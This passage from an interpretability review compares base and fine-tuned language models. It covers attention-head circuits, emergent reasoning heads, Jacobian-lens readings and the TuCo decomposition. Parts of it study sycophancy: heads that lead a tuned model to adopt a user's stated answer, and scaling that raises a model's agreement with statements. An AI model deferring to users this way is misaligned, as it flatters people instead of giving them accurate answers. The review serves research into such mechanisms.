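The late heads are almost unchanged. The early heads are also present in the base model, but most have a larger effect after tuning. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads have an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. An effect of 0.116 means copying one head's output recovers 11.6% of the difference between the two runs.

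That doubling probably overstates the amplification. Chen and colleagues chose the heads for their large effects in the tuned model, and some of them will have reached the top ten partly by chance. The slope of 1.33, which uses all the early heads, is a fairer estimate.

The tuned model also kept its chat template, while the base model received plain text. The template could have strengthened the early heads' effects even if fine-tuning did not change how they treat identical input. The near-perfect match among late heads suggests that the template did not alter every head's effect, but those heads serve a different function, so the early heads could still have been affected. Running the tuned model without the template would test this. Because the matched prompts contain an assertion without a speaker, the comparison shows that the base model can pick up a stated answer, but not that it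 defers to a user.

### New heads after reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, reached a different conclusion about models trained to reason at length. They traced circuits for competition mathematics problems before and after training, and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the later circuit. After distillation, the circuit still contained about two thirds of the original heads and all of the original feed-forward networks, and it had gained many new heads.

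Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions also added many heads to the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps. Most stayed until the end of training. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an answer for being better than other answers to the same question. Training with it added fewer heads, and many of them later dropped out.

The disagreement with the other two studies is partly about what counts as new. Seven of the ten strongest early heads survived in the sycophancy study, which is close to two thirds. A circuit also includes only the highest-scoring connections, so with a cutoff of 1, a head whose score rises from 0.95 to 1.05 counts as emergent, while one that rises from 1.1 to 5 does not.

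Park and colleagues also used different inputs for the two models. To trace each circuit, they compared a clean text with a corrupted one. For the original model, the clean text began in that model's usual style, and the corrupted text began in the style of the reasoning model. For the reasoning model, they swapped the two. Some heads may therefore have appeared in the reasoning model's circuit because the researchers were now measuring a preference for reasoning-style text.

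Ablation gave mixed results. They set the outputs of about five to ten emergent heads to zero in two distilled models:

| Test | 1.5B model, intact | 1.5B model, ablated | 7B model, intact | 7B model, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.6% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| AMC | 66.2% | 59.0% | 81.9% | 78.3% |

The smaller model got worse on all three tests, but the larger one improved on two. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the smaller model's loss on AIME 2024 is one problem and the larger model's gain is four. These results do not establish that the emergent heads are generally necessary for reasoning.

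Another experiment took heads that had entered the circuit after 100 steps of GRPO and halved their outputs in the original model, before any GRPO training. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on AIME 2024, but rose from 56% to 63% on MATH and from 38.5% to 42.1% on AMC. If these changes are more than noise, these emergent heads were already influencing the model's answers before GRPO.

### Large changes and important components

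A component can change a lot without mattering much for the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

Li and colleagues measured how far each layer's attention weights had moved from those of the base model. They then used attribution patching to find the 400 most important connections in the tuned model and added up their scores by layer. Importance was concentrated in relatively few layers, often not the ones whose attention weights had changed most. They call the relationship between weight change and importance weak, although in the main text they support this with plots by layer instead of a correlation coefficient.

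One possible reason is that even a large shift in attention weight between tokens with similar value vectors barely changes a head's output.

The researchers compared attention before and after fine-tuning but measured importance only afterwards. The important components may have been just as important in the base model, or fine-tuning may have made them important.

One of their interventions does show that fine-tuning can disturb components that other tasks use. Models fine-tuned on one task lost more performance on a different task when the two tasks had more of their important components in common. When they froze the shared components during fine-tuning, the models lost less.

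### The Jacobian lens before and after post-training

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a production model with its base model. Gurnee and colleagues ran both models on the same prompts and applied the Jacobian lens at the same tokens. The lens shows what a hidden state tends to make a model output.

In one example, a user mentions taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and then says the pain is gone. At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the post-trained model's readings included "safe" for the lower dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the higher one. The base model's readings were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both. The two models gave similar replies to the examples, so the main difference was when the assessment appeared. The researchers found the same pattern in nine prompts that mention a bereavement. Words of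 sympathy were prominent in both models during the reply, but appeared more strongly in the post-trained model while it was still processing the user's message.

In a larger test with 40 concepts, the researchers told each model not to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the readings of both models in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials with the post-trained model and 17% with the base model. For "damn", the figures were 82% and 30%. Neither appeared when the researchers told the models to think about the concept.

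Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the kind of working memory the lens detects, and that post-training fills it with the assistant's point of view. They are more tentative about the suppression test, because the words follow from the instruction but the experiment does not show that the model is reacting to its own failure.

A difference in readings can also have two sources, because the lens multiplies a hidden state by an averaged Jacobian. With J_B and J_T now standing for the two models' averaged Jacobians, the difference before normalisation and unembedding is

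J_T h_T − J_B h_B = J_T(h_T − h_B) + (J_T − J_B)h_B

The first term comes from the changed hidden state and the second from the changed Jacobian. We can separate them by applying each model's Jacobian to both models' hidden states, keeping the normalisation and unembedding the same. If "unsafe" appears for the post-trained hidden state with either Jacobian, but never for the base one, the hidden state has changed. If it also appears for the base hidden state, but only with the post-trained Jacobian, the base model may have already represented the danger without tending to output words about it.

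### TuCo's exact split of a tuned model

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, divide a tuned model's computation into a pretraining part and a fine-tuning part. At each layer, they give the tuned model's hidden state x to both the base layer and the tuned layer. If f_B(x) and f_T(x) are what the two layers would add to the residual stream, then

pretraining part = f_B(x)

fine-tuning part = f_T(x) − f_B(x)

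The two parts add up to f_T(x). The method adds both to the residual stream and repeats the procedure at the next layer, so the run reproduces the tuned model exactly. It needs the weights of both models, but no assumptions about how the developers did the fine-tuning.

To summarise a whole run, Nuti and colleagues add up each part over all layers at the last token. Call the two sums P and T. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, is

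TuCo = ‖T‖₁ / (‖P‖₁ + ‖T‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Because the method adds the vectors before measuring their size, fine-tuning parts that cancel across layers leave no trace in it.

They tested TuCo on chats and on 97-token excerpts from web pages. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time, compared with 63% in the ninth. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the kind of text, which is a good reason to include both chats and web text in a Jacobian comparison.

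The fine-tuning part also affects behaviour. Multiplying it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer raised or lowered how often the models agreed with statements about politics, religion and personality. When the researchers chose the factor that raised agreement most on one set of questions, agreement on other questions rose by an average of 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

However, the pretraining part is the base layer's response to a hidden state that fine-tuning has already altered, not what the base model would have computed on the same text. If fine-tuning changed only the first layer, the fine-tuning part of every later layer would be zero, and TuCo would attribute those layers' altered outputs entirely to pretraining. The split would also be exact for two unrelated models of the same shape, so its exactness is not evidence that the two parts correspond to separate mechanisms.

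TuCo is closely related to the paired Jacobian identity. The derivative of its fine-tuning part is J_T(x) − J_B(x), the effect of the changed weights at the tuned hidden state. This corresponds to changing the hidden state first and the weights second.

Nuti and colleagues also use Jacobians to prove a bound on how far apart the two models' final hidden states can be. The bound contains the factor (1 + k)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and k limits how strongly a base layer's added output can respond to a change in its input. With k = 1 and 32 layers, this factor is about 4.3 billion. The bound helps motivate the definition of TuCo but is unlikely to give a useful estimate of the distance.

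The method treats each layer as a whole, and dividing a layer between attention and the feed-forward network brings back the problem of the interaction term. In the one-number layer, changing attention's constant from −2 to −1 changes the layer's added output from −1.2 to −0.8. The fine-tuning part is therefore 0.4, the sum of +1 from the change in attention's own output and −0.6 from the unchanged feed-forward network's response to it. A researcher could assign the −0.6 to attention, whose weights changed, or to the feed-forward network, whose output changed.

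Pandere and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Park and colleagues compared components by their effects on particular tasks, while TuCo and the Jacobian lens combine both sub-blocks. None of them measured the attention, feed-forward and interaction terms in both a base model and its tuned version. Their results make it plausible that many attention heads keep their roles through fine-tuning, but they don't show whether attention's Jacobian changes more or less than the feed-forward network's.
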